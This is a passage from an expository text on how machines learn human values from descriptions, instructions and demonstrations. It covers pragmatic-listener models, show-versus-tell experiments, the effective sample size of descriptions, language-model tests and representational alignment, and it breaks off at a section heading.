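One explanation is that listeners ask themselves why the speaker chose those words and not others. A listener who does this is called a pragmatic listener. Cognitive scientists have modelled this idea in the three-part Rational Speech Acts framework, which Sumers and colleagues build on in their work on mushrooms.

A literal listener, L₀, knows only what words mean in the dictionary. If u is what the speaker says and w is a possible state of the world, then

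L₀(w | u) ∝ T(u, w)

where T is 1 if u is true of w and 0 if it is false. The speaker, S₁, wants this listener to end up with the right belief and chooses words accordingly:

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), with U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)

The number β measures how reliably the speaker picks the most useful words. The pragmatic listener, L₁, then reasons backwards from the words to the state of the world that would have led the speaker to choose them:

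L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

Here P(w) is how likely the listener thought each state was beforehand.

Suppose there were four cookies, and Alice tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies." Bob already knew that she had eaten at least one and thought every number from one to four equally likely. "Some" is literally true even if she ate all four, so a literal Bob still gives that possibility a 25% chance. But if she had eaten all four, "all" would have made a literal listener certain of it, while "some" would have left him at 25%. With β = 1, she would then have said "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. If she had eaten fewer, "all" would have been false, so she would always have said "some". A pragmatic Bob therefore takes "some" to mean "some but not all", even though Alice didn't say "not all". He puts the chance that she ate all four at 0.2 / 3.2, or about 6%. With β = 3, it drops to about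 0.5%.

This kind of reasoning can recover what a speaker leaves unsaid because it seems obvious, but it helps less with cases the speaker didn't foresee. If the guide never thought about rain, the choice of the word "spotted" is no evidence about what to do after a storm. The novice would have to reason from the danger of poisoning instead.

### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

In the cookie example, Alice wants Bob to have a true belief. Sumers and colleagues assume instead that a speaker wants the listener to choose well. In their imaginary wood, a mushroom's value is the sum of its features' values. Green adds 2, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red and a plain cap make no difference. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, and the listener picks one mushroom per patch.

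An instruction names one kind of mushroom to take. A literal listener takes that kind wherever it grows and otherwise picks at random, so the instruction specifies only part of a policy. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2". A literal listener then rules out all reward functions that give green a different value, and picks whatever looks best under the rest.

Which message is more useful depends on the horizon, the number of decisions that the listener will make on the strength of it. If the horizon is H, the average value of a message u is

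U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

U_present is the value of the listener's pick in the patch the speaker can see. U_future is the average value of a pick in patches neither of them has seen yet.

Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. "Take the spotted red one" is worth 1 here. But only a third of all possible patches contain a spotted red mushroom, so its average value in the future is just 0.25. "Green is worth 2" is no use in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, and a random pick is worth −0.67 on average. In future patches, however, the description is worth about 1.28 per pick. The formula gives the following averages:

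| Horizon | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.08 |

The instruction is better for up to two picks, and the description is better after that. Sumers and colleagues simulated a speaker who could choose from all possible messages. When the listener had few picks to make, the speaker focused on the best mushroom in view. With more picks it warned about blue, and with even more it recommended green, although green did not matter in the current patch. Across all 84 possible patches, instructions did best when the listener made a single choice under close supervision, and descriptions did better when the listener had to act on its own. Instructions had only a small advantage for a single choice, because a well-chosen description is often enough to pick out one mushroom from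 three. This advantage grows with the number of options.

A pragmatic listener can learn more from an instruction than the action it names. If the guide recommends a spotted red mushroom over a plain red one, spots are probably good. The listener asks which reward functions would have made this message the best one to send, much as one can treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted.

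Sumers and colleagues tested whether people talk as the model predicts by having participants act as guides for tourists. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three that the guide could not. The guides chose each message from nine instructions and sixteen descriptions. The 99 participants who passed the attention checks each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. Nearly all the participants used both instructions and descriptions. They preferred instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more.

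The researchers then gave these messages to simulated learners, which went on to learn by trial and error. They measured each learner's regret, the total value it lost through imperfect choices while learning. After 25 picks, average regret was 12.14 for learners without advice, 10.23 for those that took the message literally, and 9.42 for pragmatic listeners given the horizon. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from the literal message, and the rest from inferring why the guide had chosen it. Pragmatic reasoning helped mainly with instructions, which convey little about other mushrooms when taken literally.

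The setting removed some of the gaps that words usually leave. The guides could choose only from a fixed menu, and the learners knew exactly what "spotted" meant. The guides were also more honest than the model predicted. A speaker who cares only about the listener's choices has reason to exaggerate, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2 to make sure the listener takes the spotted one. The guides regularly chose the true value instead, even when it was less effective. A listener who relied on this honesty could infer more from what they said.

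### Mistaking an ordinary choice for a lesson

A pragmatic listener relies on assumptions about the speaker, and it can draw the wrong conclusion if those assumptions are false. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) illustrate this with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. The person takes the pavement.

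If grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere might take either route. If the robot sees that person avoid the grass, it should lower its estimate that grass is allowed, say from 50% to 33%. But someone who wanted to teach the robot that grass is allowed would have walked on it, so a robot that thinks it is being taught will conclude that grass is forbidden. If the person was not teaching, this conclusion is unjustified.

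The opposite mistake is to treat a lesson as ordinary behaviour, and Milli and Dragan proved that it is never the worse of the two. Let D be a person who is just doing the task and T one who is teaching. Let R_D be a robot that responds in the best possible way to D, and R_T one that does the same for T. If V is the result for person and robot together, then

V(T, R_T) ≥ V(T, R_D) ≥ V(D, R_D) ≥ V(D, R_T)

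The first inequality holds because R_T is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher adapts to R_D and so does at least as well with it as a person who is just doing the task. The third holds because R_D is the best response to a person who is just doing the task. A robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just doing the task therefore gets V(T, R_D), which is at least as good as the V(D, R_T) it would get from the opposite mistake. The proof covers any situation in which the person and the robot share a goal, so it applies to words as well as demonstrations.

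Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. As expected, the robot that assumed it was being taught did badly with people who were just crossing the grid. Surprisingly, the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was too small to be reliable. One reason is that people vary. The model of a teacher was a better fit than the model of someone doing the task for only 70% of the people who were meant to be teaching. Milli and Dragan also proved that a model can predict people's behaviour more accurately and still lead to worse guesses about what they want.

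A listener can also infer too much from words. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a speaker who considered only the patch in view and a listener who assumed the speaker was thinking further ahead. The listener read general lessons into remarks about a single patch and did worse than a listener who took the words literally.

Their remedy is to have the listener infer the horizon together with the reward function:

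L₁(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here w is a reward function and s is the patch that the speaker can see. The listener considers several possible horizons and weights each by how well it explains the message. The kind of message is evidence about the horizon. "Take the spotted red one" suggests that the speaker is thinking about this patch, so the listener generalizes cautiously, while "Spots are good" suggests a longer view and supports a broader conclusion.

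In the experiment with human guides, this listener had a regret of 9.55, close to the 9.42 of the listener that knew the horizon. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon, one short and one long, had regrets between 9.6 and 9.8. Both did better than the literal listener, which had a regret of 10.23, so a fixed assumption about the speaker did no harm on average in this experiment, where it was right for some of the messages.

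Inferring the horizon guards against one kind of mistake about the speaker, but people can differ from a model in other ways. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who taught only some of the time, the robot designed to expect teaching lost about ten percentage points of accuracy but was still more accurate than the literal one. Real people must therefore have differed from the model in some further way, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

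## When telling works better than showing

Sometimes words are the only practical choice. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) points out that some facts are dangerous to learn by observation, such as that a plant is poisonous, and others can only rarely be observed, such as that lightning strikes tall objects. When both words and examples are practical, which works better depends on how complex the rule is, whether teacher and learner share the concepts needed to state it, and how far the learner can trust the words.

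### Complex rules

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared telling with showing in a two-player online game. The learner steered a figure around a screen and had eight seconds per round to collect objects. Some objects added a point and others took one away, but the learner could see only what the objects looked like. The teacher could also see their values but could not move the learner's figure. After each round, some teachers sent the learner text messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the researchers asked the learners which kinds of object were good.

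The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds, as with the mushrooms that differed in colour, spots and size. The simplest rules used one feature. For example, all blue objects might be good. Rules of medium difficulty combined two features, so solid pink objects and hollow blue ones might be good, whatever their shape. The hardest rules used all three.

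In the first experiment, 208 pairs completed all ten rounds. As the rules became more complex, learners' accuracy fell with both language and demonstrations, but the advantage of language grew. The researchers' regression implies that the odds of judging a given kind of object correctly were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the middle ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. These figures are approximate because the regression assumes that the gap widens steadily.

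The middle rules are hard to teach by demonstration. Half of the pink objects are good, as are half of the blue, half of the solid and half of the hollow, so no single feature predicts whether an object is good. A learner who watches the teacher collect a solid pink triangle has to work out that colour matters only in combination with fill, whereas a teacher who can write needs only "solid pink and hollow blue are good".

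Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer simpler rules than learners who received language instruction. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, they might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. The novice who assumed that only one feature of a mushroom mattered made the same mistake. The statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak, and some of the simplification may have come from the teachers, since a rough rule that someone can apply in eight seconds may earn more points than an exact one.

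### Shared concepts

Most teachers who used language referred to colours, shapes and fills, which both players could see. In a second experiment, the researchers hid these features from some teachers, who saw only where the objects were and what they were worth. This experiment used only the simplest and middle rules, and 284 pairs completed all the rounds.

When teachers could not see the objects' colours or shapes, teaching by language worked much less well, while demonstration was largely unaffected. Teachers who used language wrote about positions instead, with messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Such a message helps with only one screen, because the next has different objects in the top left corner. These teachers wrote more than those who could see the features, yet even with the simplest rules their learners earned fewer points in total than learners who watched demonstrations.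 They could in principle have conveyed plenty of information, and one teacher did report the value of every object in every round, but the learner still had to work out the rule from the list.

A demonstrator did not need to know what the learner saw. About 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, which required knowing only where the good objects were. These scores also mean that most of the demonstrators were simply playing well. If they had chosen their moves to be informative, as teachers did in the work of Ho and colleagues, language might have had a smaller advantage.

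Demonstration and language also divided the work differently between teacher and learner. With the middle rules, demonstrators found the game easy and their learners found it hard. When teachers used language, both players found it easy if they shared the features and hard if they did not. Demonstration leaves most of the work to the learner, so it is attractive when people's time costs much more than a machine's.

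An earlier version of the game used finer gradations of value. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, gave each object a value between −10 and 10. Circles were good, triangles worthless and squares bad, while colour determined how good or bad they were. The average scores of 164 pairs in the final results were as follows:

| Channel | Teacher saw shapes, colours and values | Teacher saw only values |
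|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who could not see the shapes and colours barely helped. People who could see the values for themselves averaged 168. The difference between 98 and 105 could be due to chance.

When teachers could see everything, messages and demonstrations produced similar scores but taught learners different values. The researchers estimated what each learner valued from the objects they collected, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. Learners who watched demonstrations had a stronger general preference for circles. Only those who received messages from teachers with a full view gave enough extra weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Language made the lesson more precise, but learners still depended on what these teachers thought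 to mention. Many named the best objects at once but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

### Learners without a language

People bring a lifetime of shared words to such games, so their results cannot show whether language has an advantage apart from that experience. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) tested pairs of neural networks that started with no language. The teacher network was given the value of each colour and shape, and the student network had to pick the best of three objects. Some teachers could send strings of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, none of which meant anything at first. Others could send two examples of good choices. After each pair had trained together on 128,000 games, the researchers tested it on new assignments of values.

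Demonstration worked better than language on the simplest task, which had three colours and three shapes. There are only 36 ways to assign the values in that task, and the networks that used language did well on the assignments they had trained on but worse on new ones. With four or more colours and shapes, language worked better. Its results declined only slightly at six of each, while demonstration's kept getting worse. One likely reason is that the number of possible sets of three objects rises from 84 with three colours and shapes to 7,140 with six of each, so two examples cover a much smaller share of them. The number of useful generalizations, such as "red is good", grows far more slowly.

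Language also worked better when the teacher was inexperienced. When the training games covered only 5% of the possible assignments, students that learned from demonstrations did no better than chance, while those that learned from messages did well above chance, even though their teacher used only two different messages. Two messages cannot specify the exact value of every colour and shape, so they must have conveyed something more general, such as which features tended to be good.

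The networks still relied on shared concepts, which they built over many thousands of games, with a reward whenever the student understood well enough to choose a good object. A person who wants to convey a value to a machine cannot usually practise on that scale. But the simulations suggest that the advantage of language on harder tasks does not depend on the particular words people have inherited.

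Language models have the opposite starting point, since they learn a vast shared vocabulary before anyone gives them a task. But a word can still mean different things to the user and the model. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give the example of "revert", which can mean "reply" in Indian English. A model that has read a lot of code may associate it with undoing a change. Their analysis suggests that examples can correct this if the model already knows the intended task, because one misleading instruction has a fixed influence while each new example adds evidence. But if every example carries a different misleading label, the confusion can grow along with the evidence.

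A learner also has to know how to turn a given kind of text into behaviour. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained language models on the text of short computer programs and tested whether the models could carry out the programs. The models learned little or nothing from the text alone. But if a model first trained on other programs together with worked examples, it could learn about as much from the text of a new program as from 100 examples. The models learned better from programs in code than from the same procedures in English. They were also less reliable at carrying out a program learned in training than one given in the prompt.

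### What a description is worth in examples

Several researchers have tried to measure how many examples a statement is worth. Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum, in *How many observations is one generic worth?*, discuss a model of general statements such as "Birds fly" in which hearing the statement changes a listener's beliefs exactly as much as seeing one example chosen by a teacher.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, give a more general answer for a learner that receives a description, examples or both in its prompt. They measure a description's value by its effective sample size, the number of examples that would reduce error as much as the description does. This number depends on the description's specificity, which is how little it leaves open about the task, and its reliability, which is the probability that it is about the right task.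 A detailed instruction can still be out of date or meant for a different task.

Their model is linear regression, a standard way of predicting a number from a weighted sum. Suppose a mushroom's value depends on five measurements:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + noise

The x's are the measurements, such as size and redness, and the w's are the weights the novice must learn. An example is one mushroom's measurements and its value y, which is slightly inaccurate because of noise with a variance of 1. Before learning anything, the novice expects each weight to be around zero with a variance of 10, so it expects most weights to lie within about three of zero.

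A description states a value for every weight. If it is about the right task, each true weight is typically within a distance τ of the stated one, and the specificity is c = 1/τ². A description accurate to about 0.1 therefore has a specificity of 100. If it is about the wrong task, the stated weights are unrelated to the true ones. A learner who knows that the reliability is p should combine the two possibilities:

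belief = p × (what the description implies) + (1 − p) × (what the learner believed before)

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted value of a new mushroom and its true value without noise. To find the description's effective sample size, we look up how many examples a learner without it would need to reach the same error. If that number is n*, and the learner with the description has seen n examples, then

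effective sample size = n* − n

For a description that is certainly about the right task, the calculation takes three steps. Let d be the number of weights, here five.

1. With the description alone, the error is d/c, or 5/100 = 0.05.
2. With t examples and no description, the error is d/(t − d − 1), provided the learner knew very little beforehand and t is larger than d + 1.
3. The two errors are equal when t − d − 1 = c, so the description is worth c + d + 1 examples.

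With five weights and a specificity of 100, the description is worth 106 random examples. It would be worth only 100 if every example gave the learner equal information about every weight. Random examples give more information about some combinations of weights than others, so the learner needs six more to make up for this.

The formula agrees with the experiments that descriptions become more valuable as tasks become more complex, at least if complexity means more weights to learn. For a task with 50 weights, an equally specific description is worth about 151 examples. These numbers depend on how precise the description is compared with a single example, so they do not measure the power of language in general. If the examples were noisier, the same description would replace more of them.

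### When the description may be wrong

If there is a 10% chance that the same description is about the wrong task, its value before any examples are given falls from about 106 examples to 4.7.

To see why, consider what the novice should do with it. Without examples, nothing shows whether the description applies, so the best policy is to multiply every stated weight by 0.9. If p is 0.9, the initial variance of each weight is 10, and τ² is 0.01, the error is

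5 × [(1 − 0.9²) × 10 + 0.9² × 0.01] ≈ 9.5

That error is much lower than the 50 with no information, but about 190 times the 0.05 a learner would get if the description were certain to apply. A learner without the description needs fewer than five examples to do as well.

Making a description more specific barely helps if it might be about the wrong task. When the specificity rises from 1 to 100, the value of a fully reliable description rises from 5.9 examples to about 106, while that of the doubtful one rises only from 4.1 to 4.7. Even a small doubt reduces a description's value substantially. With a specificity of 10, a fully reliable description is worth 15.9 examples, one with a 1% chance of being about the wrong task is worth 9.0, and one with a 10% chance is worth 4.7.

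The exact numbers depend on the model, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind applies much more widely. If a description has a 10% chance of being irrelevant, at least 10% of the initial squared error remains until examples arrive, however detailed the description is. Making an instruction for the wrong task longer and more careful does not make it more relevant.

Examples can restore most of the lost value. Nguyen and colleagues calculated what several descriptions of the five weights are worth at the start, and what they still add once the learner has seen 100 examples:

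| Description | Value before any examples | Value after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and certainly relevant | 106 | 103 |
| Precise, with a 10% chance of being irrelevant | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Precise about four of the five weights | 4.6 | 68.5 |
| Precise about three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |
| Vague but certainly relevant | 4.7 | 0.45 |

Examples provide evidence of whether a doubtful description applies. Its prediction for the next mushroom will typically be off by about 1 if it applies, mostly because of the noise, and by about 10 if it does not. A novice can often tell the difference after one or two mushrooms.

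The value of the description still rises slowly at first, because a novice who discovers that it is wrong has yet to learn what is right. With fewer than five examples, the novice cannot work out all five weights, and most of the average error comes from the cases where the description was irrelevant. The description is worth 6.7 after five examples, 18.5 after eight, and 83.5 after 100. A vague description, which examples cannot make more precise, adds almost nothing by the time the novice has seen 100 mushrooms.

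A partial description also gains value as the novice sees more examples, but for a different reason. If it covers three weights and leaves out two, the missing two cause nearly all of the error at the start, so the description reduces the novice's uncertainty only about as much as three examples would. Once further examples have roughly settled the missing two, precise information about the other three noticeably reduces the error that remains.

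In the third row of the table, a description that leaves out one weight in five loses about 96% of its initial value. Cuellar and colleagues found in their experiment with blocks that people often leave out more than that when they give instructions.

A description can have a high effective sample size and still reduce the learner's error only slightly. After 100 examples the error is about 0.05, and the doubtful description reduces it to about 0.03. That reduction is worth 83.5 examples because each further example helps so little at that stage. At the start, the same description cuts the error from 50 to about 9.5, but this is worth fewer than five examples. Someone deciding whether to write a description should therefore consider the size of the error as well as the number of examples saved.

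### Language models and the ideal learner

Nguyen and colleagues next compared real learners with the ideal one, which combines all its information according to the laws of probability. They first trained small neural networks on the regression task itself. These came close to the ideal, but how much they relied on descriptions depended on how often descriptions had been right in training. Networks trained on descriptions that were wrong 10% of the time relied on them too little when every description in the test was right, and got only 60% of the possible value from them. Networks trained only on correct descriptions kept relying on them when some in the test were wrong. After six or more examples, these networks did worse with a description than without one.

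Language models do not train on this task, so the researchers put the relevant probabilities in the prompt. They also made the task simpler. Each model saw a few numbers scattered around an unknown average and had to predict the next number. A description stated roughly where the average lay, and the most precise one was as informative as 36 examples. The table gives its measured value for four models:

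| Learner | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 28 |

Several models matched the ideal almost exactly when they used reasoning, which means working through the problem before answering. Without reasoning, the models gave too little weight to the precise description, even though they had the same information. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, still made arithmetic mistakes when it reasoned.

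The researchers then made the description wrong in 10% of cases and stated this in the prompt. For the ideal learner, the description's value fell to 5.0 examples. With reasoning, it was worth 4.8 examples to GPT-6 Sol, 5.0 to Opus 4.6 and 3.2 to Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was worth only about 1 to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6. It would have been worth 0.3 to a learner that kept its trust in the description at 90% whatever the examples showed, so nearly all of the value came from noticing when the examples contradicted the description.

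The models could do this only if they knew what to expect when a description was wrong. In this test, the prompt stated that the average could then be any whole number from 100 to 999. In another test, the prompt stated only that the description had a 50% chance of being wrong and that the average would be unknown if it was. Most of the models gave the description about half its normal weight, whatever the examples showed. When the prompt stated what the average could be instead, the share of GPT-6 Sol's answers that closely matched the ideal rose from 10% to 90%. A warning that an instruction may be wrong is therefore more useful if it gives some idea of what would be true instead.

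Ordinary wording also caused problems. When the prompt gave the average as one number "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 often just repeated the first number. In one case, it gave the description a weight of 0.72 when the ideal was 0.20. This comparison is a little unfair because "give or take" does not specify an exact distribution, though people rarely specify one when they speak.

A final experiment used descriptions in words. A company sorted messages into two folders by a rule about two of six properties, such as whether a message requested a payment or concerned travel. A message went into folder A only if both properties were as the rule required. There were 60 possible rules, and each model received some messages the company had already sorted and a note about the correct rule.

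A broad note named one of the two properties but not whether a message had to have it or lack it, which reduced the number of possible rules from 60 to 20. By itself the note did not help, because a quarter of the remaining rules would put any given message in folder A, the same share as before. After two sorted messages, it was worth 1.4 examples to the ideal learner. A specific note left only two possible rules, and its value rose from 3.7 examples to 11.4 after two sorted messages. With reasoning, Haiku 5.5 gained the equivalent of 9.9 examples from it and GPT-6 Sol gained 9.5. So these models could turn a plain English constraint into nearly the right prediction, at least when the prompt listed all the possible kinds of rule.

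### What linear regression leaves out

The regression model lets us calculate exactly what a description is worth, but leaves out several things that make values hard to describe.

The description relies on shared concepts. It gives numbers for the same five features that appear in the examples, and the learner knows which number belongs to which feature. The teachers who knew the value of every object but could not see colours and shapes lacked these shared concepts, and their messages were nearly useless. People and machines may likewise lack a shared concept for a word such as "dignity".

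It also assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the total. Even the middle rules in the online game broke this assumption, because being pink was good in a solid object and bad in a hollow one. Many values depend on context in the same way. Sharing a person's address is helpful if they have asked for a delivery and harmful if a stalker is looking for them.

In the model, a description is either about the right task or irrelevant to it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a real description may be right about some parts of a task and wrong about others. A code of conduct may handle privacy well and medical advice badly, and evidence that supports the privacy guidance may lead a learner to trust the medical guidance too. The model also takes a description's reliability, p, as known. In practice nobody can look it up, and people may disagree about whether a stated principle captures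 what they want, or change their minds once they see its consequences.

The error is an average of squared mistakes over ordinary cases, so overrating a deadly mushroom counts the same as overrating a bland one by the same amount. If deadly mushrooms are rare, a learner can have a very low average error and still be dangerous.

Finally, the examples in the model are random, so a learner can eventually infer every weight from them. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a thousand more examples of the same kind would not have shown whether the goal was the coin or the wall. A learner that understood the sentence "get the coin, wherever it is" would have known at once. In such a case, a description has no finite effective sample size, because no number of the available examples could replace it.

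## Why the speed of learning values matters

Nguyen and colleagues measure learning by the number of examples it takes. Other possible measures are the number of mistakes the learner makes along the way, the time it takes, and the work people must put in.

A learner is often fast by one of these measures and slow by another. A novice who spends a season watching the guide sees thousands of examples but eats nothing poisonous. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times in an afternoon, so it is fast by the clock but slow by the number of mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' agents practised a great deal but took little human effort to train. Regret, the measure Sumers and colleagues used, counts mistakes and gives serious ones more weight.

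### The argument from mistakes

If a machine acts on values while it is still learning them, its mistakes may matter more than the other measures.

1. A learner that acts while it is still learning makes mistakes until it has learned.
2. Some mistakes are irreversible.
3. Two learners that end up equally accurate can therefore leave very different amounts of lasting damage behind them.
4. So we should judge a way of teaching values by the mistakes the learner makes on the way, as well as by its final accuracy.

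Two learners could get the same score on a final test even if one made far more mistakes while learning. If each mistake has a 1% chance of being irreversible, a learner that makes 20 mistakes has an 82% chance of avoiding an irreversible one, while a learner that makes 200 has a 13% chance.

A learner can avoid mistakes by asking for help when it is unsure. But asking takes people's time, and it works only if the learner can tell when it is unsure. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent mostly asked too late.

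Whether a mistake can be undone depends on the job. A chatbot that writes too long a summary wastes a minute of someone's time. An assistant that sends emails, deletes files or moves money can make mistakes that nobody can undo, even by restoring an earlier version of the model. The number of mistakes is only a rough guide to the damage, because some are much worse than others.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by training a system before they let it act, as with InstructGPT and Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots. Mistakes during this training waste wages and computing time but hurt nobody, so final accuracy is nearly all that matters.

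This is a good answer for values that developers know in advance and can test in realistic conditions, but it does not cover what they cannot know in advance, such as what a particular user wants. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains models that keep learning from each user's replies. When a user responds to an answer, the method recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of that answer if it had been given the response beforehand. Training then lowers the probability of the words that became less likely. For example, if a user asks for a plain yes or no and complains about getting a full sentence, training makes the extra words less likely in future.

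In one test, a second model played a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. After 200, the judge preferred them more than 95% of the time. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a similar approach that also uses each user's long-term history.

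Users of such systems get worse answers while the system learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues' adapted model eventually did at least as well as a copy of the original with the user's preferences written in its prompt. But the copy needed no practice, so a user who could have written that description would have put up with dozens of worse answers unnecessarily. This test involved only style preferences. An assistant that learned in the same way what it may spend, share or delete would face the problem described in the argument.

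### Learning from similar actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how a learner could make fewer harmful mistakes while it adapts. They focused on representational alignment, which is how closely a learner's judgements of similarity match people's. If a robot's owner scolds it for stealing candy, the robot should conclude that it must not do other things the owner considers similar, without first trying each one.

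Take two actions from their experiment, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Suppose people score actions from 0 for very immoral to 100 for very good, and the learner expects 50 from anything it knows nothing about. It has just stolen the quarter and received a score of 10. In a simplified version of the method, it then predicts the following score for refusing to pay the driver:

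predicted score = 50 + s × (10 − 50)

Here s is how similar the learner considers the two actions, from 0 to 1. If it judges similarity much as people do, s might be 0.8, so it predicts 18 and pays the driver. If it sees almost no connection and s is 0.1, it predicts 46. It will then cheat the driver whenever it predicts less than 46 for its other options, and will need a second penalty to learn what it could have inferred from the first.

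For the experiment, Wynn and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, adapted from a dataset of moral situations. People scored every action on ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and compassion, with 20 people for each quality. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were to one another.

The learner was a simple statistical program. It took its similarity judgements from one of 20 language models and could not change them. At each of 1,000 steps it was offered ten actions from a set of 25, chose one, and received almost exactly the score people had given that action. It favoured actions with high predicted scores but sometimes tried others. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested the program on the other 25 actions. They counted any choice with a score below 50 as bad.

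With the unfamiliar actions, learners whose similarity judgements were closer to people's generally did better. The correlation between representational alignment and the number of immoral choices was −0.69, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Nine of the ten qualities showed the same pattern. The exception was an action's difficulty, which varies from person to person and is not really a value.

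The results from the learning phase matter most for the argument about mistakes, but they are less clear. More aligned learners had higher average scores for all ten qualities, but they made fewer bad choices for only six. They made slightly more for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that these extra bad choices scored just under 50, while severely bad choices had become much rarer. The more aligned learners were therefore probably still safer, which the count doesn't show because it gives minor lapses and serious wrongs equal weight.

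A control experiment shows how much a poor idea of similarity can cost. One learner used people's similarity judgements directly. Another treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long, so that stealing a quarter was more like wearing a scary costume to a party than like cheating a taxi driver. The table gives the average number of bad choices in 1,000 steps:

| Quality | While learning: human similarity | While learning: text length | New actions: human similarity | New actions: text length |
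|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 35 | 633 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 | 410 | 562 |

Human similarity judgements helped much less with compassion when the actions were new. When the researchers rewarded the learners for choosing actions with long descriptions, the learner with human judgements made 72 bad choices while learning, whereas the learner that compared description lengths made 31.

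The task also made similarity less useful than it would be in the real world. With 25 actions and nearly exact feedback, a learner that tried each action once and remembered the scores would make at most 25 bad choices, except when all ten options were bad. The learner that used human similarity judgements averaged 38 bad choices for morality. Similarity should be more useful when there are too many actions to try each one.

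Wynn and colleagues also had nine chatbots play the game themselves, with the actions and past scores given as text. The chatbots hardly ever chose an immoral action. The worst averaged about three such choices, and most averaged less than one. This supports the view that developers can do much of the teaching in advance, at least for widely shared moral views.

The experiment's implications for adapting to individuals are less clear. The scores were averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the learners were acquiring a common opinion. The choices also had no lasting consequences, since a learner that cheated the driver moved on to the next step.

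### When partial agreement is worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a reason why some moves towards human-like similarity judgements may not speed up learning.

Imagine a guide who describes an unseen mushroom by answering questions such as "Is it more like a chanterelle or a fly agaric?" The novice interprets each answer by his own idea of similarity. If guide and novice disagree on a fraction e of such comparisons, each answer conveys at most this many bits of useful information:

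C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the novice and the guide never disagree, each answer conveys one bit. If they disagree 10% of the time, the novice needs at least 1.9 times as many answers to learn the same amount. At 30% he needs 8.4 times as many, and at 45% about 138 times. At 50%, the answers are no better than coin tosses. Above 50%, learning becomes easier again if the novice knows how often they disagree. For example, if he knows they disagree 90% of the time, he can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time.

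Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements to measure each model's alignment with people. The models then learned new categories from one to 80 examples per category. The most aligned models learned best, but the least aligned ones did better than those in between. The order was the same for photographs that most such models misclassify. The five most aligned models identified 60% of these correctly, the five closest to average alignment 10%, and the five least aligned 31%. Differences in alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example.

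The theory matches the data only loosely, because it puts the worst point at 50% agreement, and the average model may not be at that point. It is also risky to conclude that a model whose concepts are very unlike human ones would learn values quickly. Such a model can learn to recognise bicycles from a few photographs if its concepts happen to separate bicycles from other things, but human values depend more directly on what people consider alike. When Wynn and colleagues gradually corrupted a simulated learner's similarity judgements, it made more and more immoral choices, and eventually did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. Still, making a model's concepts slightly more human may not make it learn faster.

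### Criticism and scores

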